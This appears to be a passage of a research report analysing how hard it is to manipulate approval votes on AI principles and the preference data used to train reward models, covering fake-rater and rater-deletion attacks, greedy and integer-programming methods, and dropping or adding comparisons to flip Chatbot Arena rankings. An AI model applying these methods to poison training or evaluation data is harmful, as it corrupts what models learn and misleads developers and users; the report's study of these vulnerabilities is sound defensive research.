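The exception for minimax matters only for small committees, because the method has to check every committee that contains the targets. There is only one such committee with one seat and one target, but there are far too many to check with 95 seats. Yang proves that if k can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a budget of zero. Yang leaves open whether deletion under minimax is fixed-parameter tractable in k.

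## When can the attack be computed quickly?

An attacker only has to plan for one particular vote. This can be easy when there are few principles, when the attacker writes the ballots, when the attacker can add or delete more raters than the minimum needed, or when the raters' ballots are short or follow a simple pattern. Examples and figures in this section without a source are this report's own calculations.

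### Few principles

Raters who cast identical ballots are interchangeable, so the attacker only has to decide how many raters to add or delete for each possible ballot. With three principles there are eight possible ballots, however many people vote. Yang uses this to write the attack as an integer program, a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers.

The following version is slightly simpler than Yang's and covers every Thiele rule. For each possible ballot S, let v_S be the number of registered raters who cast it and u_S the number of available raters in the pool who would cast it. The unknowns are x_S, the number of these registered raters to delete, and y_S, the number to add from the pool. The attacker sets up the program in four steps:

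1. Guess a committee W that contains every target in J and is going to win.
2. Require 0 ≤ x_S ≤ v_S and 0 ≤ y_S ≤ u_S for every ballot S, and keep total deletions and total additions within their budgets.
3. Write the score of each committee R after the attack as score(R) = Σ_S (v_S − x_S + y_S) × ω(|S ∩ R|).
4. For every committee R that lacks at least one target, require score(W) > score(R).

The inequalities are linear because ω(|S ∩ R|) is a fixed number for each ballot and committee. If some whole numbers satisfy them all, no committee that lacks a target can win, so the attack succeeds. If no choice of W gives the program a solution, no attack within the budget can succeed.

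In the eight-rater election, six raters approve {a, b}, two approve {c}, and there are two seats. Suppose the attacker can only delete raters and wants c in every winning committee under PAV. Let x be the number of deleted {a, b} ballots and z the number of deleted {c} ballots. If the attacker guesses W = {a, c}, the only committee without c is {a, b}, which gives one inequality:

(6 − x) + (2 − z) > 1.5 × (6 − x), or x − 2z > 2.

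The smallest solution is x = 3 and z = 0, the three deletions found earlier.

Lenstra's algorithm solves integer programs in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed. Yang concludes that adding and deleting raters, even both at once, is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of principles under every Thiele rule, and under SAV too. The size of the program depends on the numbers of principles and seats. With one target, it grows as follows:

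| Principles and seats | Possible ballots | Choices of W | Inequalities for rival committees, per W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 1,024 | 36 | 84 |
| 20 and 5 | about 1 million | 3,876 | 11,628 |
| 275 and 95 | about 6 × 10⁸² | over 10⁷⁵ | over 10⁷⁵ |

Yang's own version guesses the complete set of committees that will tie for the win, which could take about 69 billion guesses with ten principles. The version here takes 36 because it guesses only one of the winning committees. One is enough because the attacker doesn't mind which other committees tie with it, as long as they also contain the targets.

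The theorem gives little assurance that the attack can be computed quickly in practice, because the known bounds on solving time grow at least exponentially with the number of unknowns, and ten principles already allow 1,024 different ballots. Bui and colleagues similarly note that a fixed-parameter algorithm whose running time includes a factor of 2ᵏ may be useless when k is 100.

Real programs are smaller than the theorem assumes, though, because the attacker can ignore ballots that nobody cast. If 1,002 people vote, there are at most 1,002 kinds of ballot to delete. With ten principles, ordinary optimisation software could plausibly solve all 36 programs, and with 20 principles this is still conceivable. With 275 principles and 95 seats, the attacker can't write down all the inequalities for PAV or CC. Grouping raters with identical ballots would hardly help either, since few people would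 agree on every item of such a long list.

AV needs a much smaller program because the attacker can compare principles instead of committees. Yang's method tries every combination of which target finishes with the fewest approvals and which principles finish behind it. For m principles, that is at most m × 2^m combinations, or about 21 million for 20 principles. An attacker could avoid trying them all by adding a yes-or-no unknown for each rival that records whether it has to finish behind the target. With one target among 275 principles and 1,002 raters, the program for a deletion attack then has at most 1,276 unknowns. No theorem guarantees a fast solution at that size, but the program is small enough to give to a solver.

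### When the attacker writes the ballots

When an outsider writes the fake ballots for an AV vote, the best ballot approves exactly the targets, because leaving out a target gives it one fewer approval and approving anything else helps a rival.

The attacker then only has to work out how many ballots to submit. Suppose there are k seats and j targets. The targets are all safe if at most k − j other principles have as many approvals as the least popular target. Write s for the number of approvals that target has before the attack, and r for the number that the (k − j + 1)-th most popular non-target has. The smallest successful attack uses

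r − s + 1

fake raters, or none if this number is zero or less. With 95 seats and three targets, for example, the attacker looks up the 93rd most popular non-target. If it has 610 approvals and the least popular target has 400, the attacker needs 211 fake raters.

*Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2014) treats this task as manipulation by voters who have not yet voted. The paper classifies the task as solvable in polynomial time under AV and proves that it is coNP-hard under PAV, for the same reason that control with a budget of zero is hard.

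For a single target c, the attacker can submit ballots that approve only c. Under AV, PAV and CC, each such ballot adds one point to every committee with c and nothing to any other committee. If the best committee without c leads the best one with c by g points, more than g fake raters are enough. An attacker who can't compute these scores can instead use slightly more than n/k fake raters, which always works under PAV and CC. Under CC, no other ballot is better for a single target, because no ballot can add more than one point to a committee.

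When the attacker has several targets, the best fake ballots under PAV depend on the rival committees. Suppose an attacker with two fake raters wants to elect both a and c in the eight-rater election, where {a, b} starts with 9 points and the other two committees start with 8 each.

| Fake ballots | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {a, c} | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| {c} and {c} | 9 | 10 | 10 |
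| {a} and {c} | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| {a, c} and {c} | 10 | 10.5 | 10 |

Only the last pair makes {a, c} the sole winner. Principle c needs more help than a, but giving all the help to c leaves a tied with b.

Under CC, adding identical ballots that approve all the targets may not help. In the same election, {a, c} and {b, c} start level with 8 points each. A fake rater who approves {a, c} adds a point to both, because {b, c} also contains c, so the tie remains however many such raters the attacker adds. Adding one fake rater who approves only a breaks the tie, giving {a, c} 9 points and {b, c} 8.

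Splitting the fake raters into separate groups avoids this problem. If each target has its own group, whose members approve nothing else, a group size above

n/(k − j + 1)

is always enough under both CC and PAV. To see why, take a committee that lacks a target. It has at least k − j + 1 members that aren't targets, and by the argument behind the n/k limit, those members together contribute at most n points. At least one of them contributes no more than n/(k − j + 1), so replacing it with the missing target raises the score. With 1,002 real raters, 95 seats and ten targets, 12 fake raters per target are enough, or 120 in total.

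Under sequential PAV, an attacker can sometimes do better by adding a ballot that also approves a principle they don't want. Aziz and colleagues give an example with two seats, in which ties go to the principle that comes first in the alphabet. Eight voters cast the ballots {b, d}, {c, d}, {a, b, c, d}, {b, c, d}, {b, c, d}, {a, b}, {c} and {a}. Principles b, c and d have five approvals each, and a has three. Suppose the attacker wants a to win a seat. If they add a ninth voter who approves only a, the rule picks b and then c. If that voter approves {a, d} instead, d wins the first seat. Ballots that approve d then count for half in the second round, including most of those that support b and c. Principles a, b and c tie at three points each, and a takes the second seat.

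Under sequential PAV, finding a ballot that gets the target in is NP-hard even for a single fake rater. In the proof, the fake ballot breaks a series of ties, and each tie-break sets one variable in a logical formula to true or false. The target gets in only if these settings make the whole formula true. An attacker with enough fake raters can avoid this problem by having them all approve only the target, which will always get it in under sequential PAV as well.

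### Accepting a slightly larger attack

A developer who deletes raters can't write the ballots, but can often accept more deletions than the minimum. Under AV with one seat, every rival c tied with or ahead of the target p must lose s(c) − s(p) + 1 approvals, where s is the number of approvals before the attack. Deleting a rater who doesn't approve p takes one approval from each rival that rater approves, so each such rater can be treated as a set of rivals. Choosing the fewest raters to delete is therefore a set multicover problem, in which the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain each element a required number of times.

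The greedy method is to keep deleting the rater who approves the most rivals that still have approvals to lose. Suppose six raters cast these ballots:

- {a, b, c}
- {d, e, f}
- {a, b, d, e}
- {p, a, b, c, f}
- {p, c, d, e, f}
- {p}

All seven principles have three approvals, so each of the six rivals has to lose at least one. The greedy method first deletes the ballot {a, b, d, e}, which removes one approval from each of four rivals. It then has to delete {a, b, c} to lower c's count and {d, e, f} to lower f's. The last two of these three deletions would have been enough on their own.

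A standard result on covering problems shows that if no deleted ballot approves more than t of the threatening rivals, the greedy method uses at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/t times the minimum number of deletions. That sum is at most 1 + ln t, and so at most 1 + ln m for m principles. For m = 275, this bound is about 6.6, so if the minimum is ten deletions, the greedy method needs at most 66. That would be under 7 percent of 1,002 raters, while the mildest filter in Mercer's survey removed 18 percent of respondents.

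*Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) uses the covering approach to prove that the factor for deletions depends on the length of the ballots, not the number of candidates. If every rater approves ten principles, the sum above is about 2.9, no matter how many principles are on the list.

This guarantee applies only when there is one seat. With k seats, p can win with up to k − 1 rivals ahead of it, so the developer also has to choose which rivals to ignore. Ignoring the k − 1 most popular is not always best, though it is a natural choice.

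For adding raters with short ballots, Faliszewski and colleagues analyse an even cruder method. When all raters count equally, the attacker goes through the available supporters of p in any order, adding each one whose ballot leaves out at least one rival still ahead of p, and stops when no rival is ahead. If every ballot has t approvals, with t at least three, this method adds at most t times the minimum number of raters needed for p to at least tie for first place. With four approvals per ballot and 275 principles, it guarantees a factor of 4, which is better than the covering argument's 6.6.

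The proof is easiest to follow with three approvals per ballot, for p and two rivals. Let i be the largest lead any rival has over p. Each added rater shortens a lead by at most one, so every successful attack adds at least i raters. Suppose some rival z is still ahead after the crude method has added 3i raters. Fewer than i of the added ballots left z out, so at least 2i + 1 approved z. The method added the last of these only because it left out another rival, y, that was still ahead. Among the earlier ballots that approved z, fewer than i left y out, so at least i + 1 were exactly {p, y, z}. The method added the last of those only because it left out a third rival, w, that was still ahead. But at least i earlier copies of the same ballot had already left w out, enough to close any lead, so w could not have been ahead. Therefore no rival can still be ahead after 3i additions.

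### Short ballots and principles on a line

A developer can limit how many principles each rater may approve. According to Lin's results, when only one principle can win, an attack that adds raters can be computed quickly only if each ballot has at most three approvals, and an attack that deletes raters only if each ballot has at most two.

When raters have different weights, both problems become hard at fewer approvals per ballot. Survey researchers often weight respondents so that the sample matches the population, and a developer might do the same with raters. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that with weighted voters, adding is hard from three approvals per ballot and deleting from two. Any two different weights are enough to make deleting hard with two approvals. But if the number of principles is fixed and every ballot approves the same number of them, both problems can be solved in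 polynomial time, because the attacker can always add or delete the heaviest raters with a given ballot first.

Requiring the attacker to add an exact number of raters can also make the attack harder to compute. *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* (2023) shows that with three approvals per ballot, the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the attacker may add up to a given number of voters, but is NP-complete when the attacker must add exactly that number. A recruiter who has promised to supply a fixed number of raters could face the exact version. It is presumably harder because the recruiter may run out of supporters of p and have to fill the quota with raters who approve three of p's rivals.

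Above the limits, short ballots still help an attacker who can add or delete only a few voters. Yang and Guo (2013), in *The Control Complexity of r-Approval*, prove that for any fixed ballot length, adding and deleting voters are fixed-parameter tractable in the number added or deleted. For additions, they treat each ballot as a small set of candidates and limit how many added ballots can include each rival, so that none catches up with p. According to the W-hardness results, this tractability does not extend to ballots of unlimited length.

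With one seat to fill, the attack can also be computed quickly if the principles lie on a line from the most cautious to the most permissive and each rater approves one unbroken stretch of it. Yang and Guo cite a proof that finding which raters to add or delete then takes polynomial time, even with no limit on how many principles each rater may approve.

A simple sweep finds the smallest set of raters to delete. A ballot that leaves out p can't extend past it, so the developer can treat the two sides of p separately. On each side, the developer starts at the far end and moves towards p. Whenever a rival still needs to lose approvals, the developer deletes the rater who approves that rival and whose stretch reaches furthest towards p. Among the raters who approve that rival, deleting this one removes approvals from the most rivals still to be checked on that side.

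For example, the order might be a, b, c, p, with all four tied and the ballots {a}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {c} available to delete. The developer can put a and b behind p by deleting {a, b}, then put c behind p by deleting either {b, c} or {c}.

Yang and Guo also study voters who approve two or three separate stretches, such as someone who likes both very strict and very permissive principles but nothing in between. The limits for one seat are:

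| Ballots | Adding raters | Deleting raters |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly t approvals | Hard from t = 4 | Hard from t = 3 |
| Exactly t approvals, weighted raters | Hard from t = 3 | Hard from t = 2 |
| One stretch of the line, any length | Easy | Easy |
| Exactly t approvals in at most two stretches | Easy for every fixed t, hard if t can grow | Hard from t = 3 |
| Exactly t approvals in at most three stretches | Hard from t = 4 | Hard from t = 3 |

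The sweep fails when a ballot has two stretches, because one ballot can affect rivals on both sides of p, or rivals far apart on the same side. The rater whose stretch reaches furthest in one place may help least elsewhere.

A short list of principles about when a model should refuse a request might nearly fit on a line. A list that covers politeness, sources and privacy probably wouldn't, since a rater's view on one is a poor guide to their views on the others. Short ballots don't make committee attacks easy to compute in general either. Under PAV and CC, checking whether a target is safe is hard even with two approvals per ballot.

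## Does worst-case hardness stop a real attacker?

The idea of using computational hardness to protect a vote began as a defense against voters who misreport their preferences, rather than against people who add or delete voters. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite each proved that under almost every rule for choosing one winner from three or more ranked candidates, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. The only exceptions are dictatorships and rules under which no more than two candidates can ever win. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) argued in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* that this opportunity is of little use to a voter who can't find a false ranking that works.

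Their example was a scoring rule from chess tournaments. Each candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests won minus the number lost, and a tie goes to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. The votes are quick to count, but deciding whether some false ranking would make a chosen candidate win is NP-complete. Moving a favourite up the ranking can backfire, because each contest the favourite wins also raises the tie-break total of every rival who beat the favourite. Many common rules avoid this problem. When voters give points by rank, for instance, a cheat can put the favourite first and then fill each lower place with any candidate who won't overtake the favourite from there.

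In 1992 the same three researchers applied the idea to control. According to Hemaspaandra and colleagues, the three found that working out which voters to add or delete to elect a chosen candidate is easy under plurality, where each voter's top choice gets one point. The same problem is NP-hard under Condorcet's rule, which elects a candidate only if it beats every other one head to head.

Computational hardness protects the vote even if the attacker knows every ballot, and a faster computer hardly helps. If the search doubles with each extra principle, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more principles in the same time. Hardness would also work against a developer who deletes raters, whereas identity checks only keep out outsiders. Under AV and the sequential rules, the developer can count the vote quickly, while anyone planning an attack faces an NP-hard problem.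 All of this assumes that P differs from NP, which nobody had proved by December 2026.

### Is misreporting usually easy?

NP-hardness only rules out a fast method that works on every input. An attacker would be happy with one that works on most votes. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006), gave a very simple one for a group of voters who coordinate their ballots:

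1. Cast any ballots at all and note the winner, c₁.
2. For each other candidate c₂, have the whole group rank c₂ first and c₁ last, and count again.
3. Stop as soon as somebody other than c₁ wins.

With ten candidates, the method takes at most ten counts. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it finds every candidate the group can elect if there are exactly two such candidates and the voting rule is not perverse. A rule is perverse here if it still elects c₁ when the whole group ranks c₂ first and c₁ last, even though other ballots from the group would have elected c₂. If 90 percent of the elections a group can influence meet both conditions, the method succeeds in at least that share. Conitzer and Sandholm expect most elections to qualify, because candidates' scores tend to spread out as the electorate grows, so there are rarely three candidates a small group could elect. Their experiments with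 common voting rules supported this.

The theorem is about misreporting, but it is also relevant to fake raters, since the attacker writes the ballots in both cases. It is little help in choosing which real raters to delete. Its condition that there are exactly two possible winners is also less plausible for a long list of principles, where several may have a chance at the last places.

Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections can be manipulated often*, asked how often a voter gains by misreporting at random. Suppose n voters rank three candidates uniformly at random, and let M_i be the probability that voter i benefits from switching to another random ranking. If the rule treats all candidates alike and disagrees with every dictatorship in at least a fraction ε of possible elections, then

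Σ_i M_i ≥ Cε²,

where C is a positive constant. At least one voter therefore succeeds with probability Cε²/n or more. This falls slowly enough as n grows that guessing could be a workable way to cheat.

With three candidates, though, a voter has only six possible rankings and can try them all. The theorem would undermine computational hardness only if it also held for more candidates, which Friedgut and colleagues conjectured it does. They also call uniformly random preferences "certainly unrealistic". *A Quantitative Gibbard Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality* (2014) dropped the requirement that the rule treat all candidates alike. None of these theorems covers adding or deleting real voters. *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011) surveys the evidence on both sides, also for voters who misreport their preferences.

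In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) raise an objection that does cover control. They studied single-peaked preferences, in which the candidates lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite point. Many hardness results for both manipulation and control disappear in such electorates, so in their view hardness never protected these elections.

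*Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (2024) cites evidence that real elections rarely have the structure that makes attacks easy to compute. Structure may also help an attacker less when the vote elects a committee. Faliszewski and colleagues describe follow-up work by Kusek and others on bribery in AV committee elections with structured ballots, where many of the problems were, somewhat surprisingly, intractable. Experiments are needed to find out how hard it is to compute attacks on the elections people actually hold.

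### Experiments on control

Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, ran the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. For adding and deleting voters, they tested Bucklin voting and fallback voting. Under Bucklin voting, voters rank all the candidates, and the count moves down the rankings one place at a time until some candidate appears at or above that place on more than half of the ballots. Fallback voting is closer to an approval vote because voters rank only the candidates they approve, and if nobody reaches a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins.

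The experiments used elections with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 voters and the same range of candidates, with 500 elections for each of the 36 combinations. In half of the experiments, every ballot was equally likely. The other half imitated a society with two main camps. On average, a third of voters shared one randomly chosen ballot, another third shared a second, and the rest voted at random. The attacker could add or delete up to a third as many voters as had registered.

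The program first ruled out some cases where the attack could not succeed. It then sorted the voters by how much they helped the target and searched through sets of them, trying the most promising first. The time limit was ten minutes.

| Rule and attack | Ran out of time, random ballots | Ran out of time, two camps | Attack found, random ballots | Attack found, two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback, adding | 13% | 13% | 4–99% | 1–41% |
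| Fallback, deleting | 16% | 12% | 2–97% | 1–39% |
| Bucklin, adding | 11% | 6% | 2–99% | 1–41% |
| Bucklin, deleting | 11% | 7% | 2–100% | 1–42% |

The last two columns give ranges from the least to the most favourable election size. Successful attacks became more common with more voters and rarer with more candidates. Rothe and Schend conclude that control is often feasible in practice despite NP-hardness, since the program reached a definite answer in 84 to 94 percent of elections.

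That average overstates how well an attacker would do in larger elections, because it includes small ones that are easy to search completely. Time ran out mainly in elections with 64 or 128 voters, which made up a third of the total. If all the timeouts had occurred there, the program would have failed on between 18 and 48 percent of these larger elections. But this was a crude search on a 2012 desktop computer. With 128 voters and up to 42 deletions allowed, there are more than 10³⁴ sets of voters to delete, so the program could rarely try them all to prove that no attack existed. A better method might well have settled many of those cases.

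*Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann, 2014) used CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, on deletion problems. The data came from PrefLib, a public library of real preferences that includes elections, sports results and hotel reviews. In the test closest to approval voting, each voter gave candidates points by rank, and the target was the first candidate on the list. CPLEX found the smallest set of voters to delete in 293 of the 331 elections and showed that no deletions would work in the other 38. The median election took 0.016 seconds and the slowest took 3.5 seconds.

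The program they used also covers approval ballots, where every score is 0 or 1. One of the elections had 299,664 voters, far more than any vote on AI principles so far, but only five candidates. The election with the most candidates had 2,819 of them but only four voters. These results are weak evidence about a vote with both 1,002 raters and 275 principles, although they suggest that a large number of raters is not an obstacle in itself.

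The contrast between theory and practice is sharpest for Condorcet's rule. Bui and colleagues classify adding and deleting voters under this rule as inapproximable, meaning that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an attack within a given factor of the smallest possible size unless P = NP. By that measure, Condorcet's rule is harder to attack than approval voting with one winner. Yet when Polyakovskiy and colleagues used the CPLEX solver on the deletion problem for 627 real elections, it took less than a tenth of a second on each. Most of these elections had fewer than ten candidates, and those with 100 to 199 candidates had at most five voters.

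### The missing experiment on approval committees

There appears to be no published experiment on adding or deleting raters in approval elections for a committee. The closest is a 2022 study by Faliszewski and colleagues, which changed approvals at random and had no attacker choosing raters. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (2026) studies votes on public projects in which an attacker changes the list of projects instead of the voters.

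A useful experiment would start with real ballots on a few hundred statements, such as those from a Polis conversation. Researchers would set aside some participants as the pool of raters to add, then pick target principles at various distances from the last seat. For each target, they would run an exact solver with a time limit, a greedy method and a random choice of raters, under AV, PAV, CC and the sequential rules. They would also have to decide how to count statements a participant never saw, which could change the results considerably.

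The main measurements would be how often the solver runs out of time and how many more raters the greedy method uses than the best attack. Hardness would give the vote almost no protection if the greedy method were nearly always within a few raters of the minimum. If it often needed several times as many, a developer who has to justify each deletion would face a real obstacle. For PAV and CC, the researchers should report the time spent computing winning committees separately from the time spent choosing raters, because the developer has to compute a winner too.

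Random changes to the ballots could serve as a baseline for deliberate attacks. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that under AV, a polynomial-time method can compute the exact probability that a given number of randomly added approvals changes the result. Comparing that probability with the success rate of those attacks would show how much the attacker gains from choosing carefully.

### Do heuristics have to fail somewhere?

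Defenders of hardness can cite a theorem that limits how rarely a fast heuristic can go wrong. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012) describe it in *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, after referring readers to a 2013 survey by Rothe and Schend for heuristics that may do well on elections. The theorem relies on a widely held assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. If that assumption is true, then for any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem, there is some ε > 0 for which the number of N-bit inputs it gets wrong does not stay below any constant multiple of 2^(N^ε).

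The theorem still allows a heuristic that is wrong on 2^√N of the inputs that are N bits long. For 10,000-bit inputs, that is 2¹⁰⁰ errors among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs, so an attacker who drew inputs at random would practically never see an error. The theorem does not show whether real votes are among the difficult inputs.

The W-hardness results are a stronger barrier in one respect, because they apply even to the small budgets that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has good reason to use. But they are also worst-case results, and they concern finding an attack that fits an exact budget. Bui and colleagues point out that their approximation methods work on some problems with no fixed-parameter algorithm, including adding voters under approval voting. An attacker who can go over budget may therefore avoid parameterised hardness as well.

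### What if the attacker doesn't know the ballots?

Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that the attacker has "free and perfect information", which most outsiders lack. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved what they believed to be the first hardness results for manipulators who are uncertain about other people's votes. Uncertainty can therefore make an attack harder to compute, and it can also make a carefully planned attack fail.

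An attacker who doesn't know exactly how raters will vote can usually compensate by adding more fake raters. Suppose the attacker polls 200 of the 1,002 raters before an AV vote, and that the target and the principle it has to overtake each have about 50 percent approval. If raters judge the two principles independently, the attacker can estimate the gap between them to within about ten percentage points, or roughly 100 approvals, with 95 percent confidence. Adding about 100 extra fake raters to cover that margin of error costs $623, at $6.23 each. PAV and CC require even less information, because the n/k limit depends only on the numbers of raters and seats.

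The missing ballots matter more to a campaign that mobilises real supporters, because it has to choose among people with mixed opinions. It can ask its own members what they would approve, but it still has to guess how everyone else voted. Under AV, public running totals would remove most of that uncertainty, because the approval counts are all an attacker needs to know about the votes already cast.

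Under PAV, approval totals are not enough for an attacker to work out how many raters to add. In the eight-rater election, a and b have six approvals each and c has two. Suppose instead that four raters approve {a, b}, two approve {a, c} and two approve only {b}. The totals are the same, but {a, b} now leads the best committee containing c by two points instead of one, so forcing c in takes three added raters who approve only c instead of two. Anonymised ballots like those Polis organisers can publish would let the attacker distinguish these cases. Incomplete information provides no protection against a developer who deletes raters after voting has closed.

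### When raters arrive one at a time

An attacker may also have to act before all the votes are in. In the online model of Hemaspaandra and colleagues, voters arrive in a fixed order, and the organiser sees each ballot and must decide at once whether to delete it. In their example, a dean collects paper ballots around a table and can slip a few into a pocket. The dean wants to know whether some choice now can guarantee success, whatever the remaining voters do.

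For some voting rules, this problem is PSPACE-complete, even with two candidates and a winner that is easy to compute. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Its hardest problems, which include many questions about who can force a win in a game, are at least as hard as anything in NP or coNP. If the rules allow only a fixed number of additions or deletions, the problem is coNP-complete in the hardest cases. Under plurality, it is easy because the organiser can assume that all future votes will go to the strongest rival and check whether the remaining budget is enough.

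The same reasoning works for AV committees, by this report's own calculation. Suppose r raters have yet to vote and the organiser can still delete d of them, with d no larger than r. In the worst case, every remaining rater approves every rival but not the target. The organiser deletes d of these ballots, and each of the other r − d cuts the target's lead by one. With k seats, the organiser can guarantee the target a place in every winning committee exactly when it now leads the k-th most popular rival by more than r − d approvals. If 102 raters have yet to vote and the organiser can delete 20, a lead of 83 is enough. No published result seems to cover online control for PAV or CC committees.

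The online problem is hard partly because the attacker must guarantee success, but most attackers would settle for a good chance. Many can also delay their decisions. A developer can filter out raters after voting closes, and an outsider can add fake raters in the final hour. If the running totals are public, the outsider will by then know nearly everything about an AV vote except the last few ballots.

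## Does the hardness carry over to the preference data that models are trained on?

Developers also train models on people's choices between responses, without any vote on principles. Someone who can add or remove the people making these choices may change what the model learns. Finding the best people to add or remove is NP-hard here too, at least in a simplified version of the problem. This hardness gives little protection in practice, because an attacker can quickly estimate how much each choice matters. Unsourced examples and figures in this section are this report's own calculations.

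### How comparisons become rewards

A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r. This model has the same role as the scoring model in Constitutional AI.

The usual formula comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b at

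P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by one point wins 73 percent of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. As Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, set out, this means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

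log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))).

The best-fitting scores put the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. Hollender and Kraiczy cite earlier proofs of this equivalence, and the reason for it is simple when every rater has compared every pair. Where the loss is smallest, the number of wins the formula predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. A response with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent, so it must have had more wins, and each win is one Borda point.

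Suppose three raters rank three responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others, but b wins seven pairwise comparisons, a wins six and c wins two. Training therefore gives b the highest reward. The fitted formula predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer b to a, although only 40 percent did. An attacker who wants a on top can add one rater with the ranking a, c, b, or delete one of the two who put b first.

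An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers who train on preferences are running a voting rule, whether or not they mean to. But the match with Borda is only approximate for real datasets, because each rater usually compares a small share of the pairs and a neural network can't set each response's score independently of the others.

### Adding and deleting voters under Borda

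Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, complete a set of results for Borda that is similar to the one for AV with one seat. Making a chosen candidate win by adding or deleting voters is NP-hard, while making one lose takes polynomial time. The hard versions are W[2]-hard in the number of voters added or deleted, so a small limit on that number doesn't make the search easy. Others had already proved this for adding, and Zhou and colleagues proved it for deleting, which had been open. Both problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

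Shorter ballots help the attacker here as well. If each voter ranks only their top t candidates and leaves the rest tied at the bottom, adding and deleting voters are easy when t is at most 2 and NP-hard when t is 3 or more. Both problems are fixed-parameter tractable when t and the budget are both small.

In a preference dataset, the candidates are the responses to one prompt, usually only a few. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise ranked four. An attack on a single prompt is therefore easy to compute. But the same rater answers many prompts, and an attacker who wants to change the winners on fifty of them has to find raters who help on all fifty. The Borda results don't apply to that version, although it resembles the covering problems used in the hardness proofs for approval votes.

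The proofs also assume that each voter's ranking is added or deleted as a whole. If responses are ranked by number of wins, a developer who can drop single comparisons has an easier task, because each dropped comparison removes one win from one response. In the example with five raters, dropping any two of b's seven wins puts a on top. When some pairs are compared more often than others, win counts and Bradley-Terry scores can rank the responses differently, so a developer who wants to change the Bradley-Terry order needs a way to estimate how each comparison affects the fit.

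### Finding the comparisons that matter most

Such a method exists, and its authors intended it as a check on leaderboards. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, give every comparison a weight, which is 1 if it counts and 0 if they drop it. The fitted scores change smoothly as a weight falls, so calculus gives an estimate Δ_n of how much dropping comparison n would change the gap between two models. For a small set of dropped comparisons, the effects roughly add up:

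new gap ≈ old gap + Σ Δ_n.

To find a promising set, the researchers then only need to sort the comparisons by Δ_n and take those that do most to close the gap. They drop that set and refit the scores, so they know for certain whether the order has changed. The method can miss a small set that would have worked, but it never reports one that doesn't. It took less than three minutes on a personal computer to process about 50,000 comparisons.

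They tested several leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses to their prompt. For comparison, they also ranked basketball teams from game results. The table shows how many dropped comparisons were enough to change first place.

| Ranking | Judged by | Comparisons dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
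| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Dropping two comparisons changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, but the change was small because the two models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. In both comparisons, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. A quality filter that removes surprising votes could therefore have changed the leader by accident.

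Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench may be more robust because of its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also covers only six models. Rankings are more sensitive when scores are close, so wider gaps between the six models' scores could be part of the explanation.

None of this contradicts the hardness results, because removing the leader from first place is destructive control, which is easy under Borda. Raising a chosen model above twenty others is hard, but the estimates Δ_n help there too, because they turn the task into a covering problem that greedy methods can solve approximately.

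Reward models are harder to analyse this way than leaderboards, which have one score per model and a loss with a single minimum. A reward model may have billions of weights, and its loss may have many minima, so estimating the effect of each comparison takes more computation and is less accurate.

### Adding votes to a leaderboard

Two studies from 2025 used historical votes to simulate attackers who add votes to Chatbot Arena, without touching the live site. One of them, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, assumes an attacker who can usually recognise the target model's responses and who votes only when that model appears.

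| Change in the target's rank | Added votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fourth to fifth | 163 | 10,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

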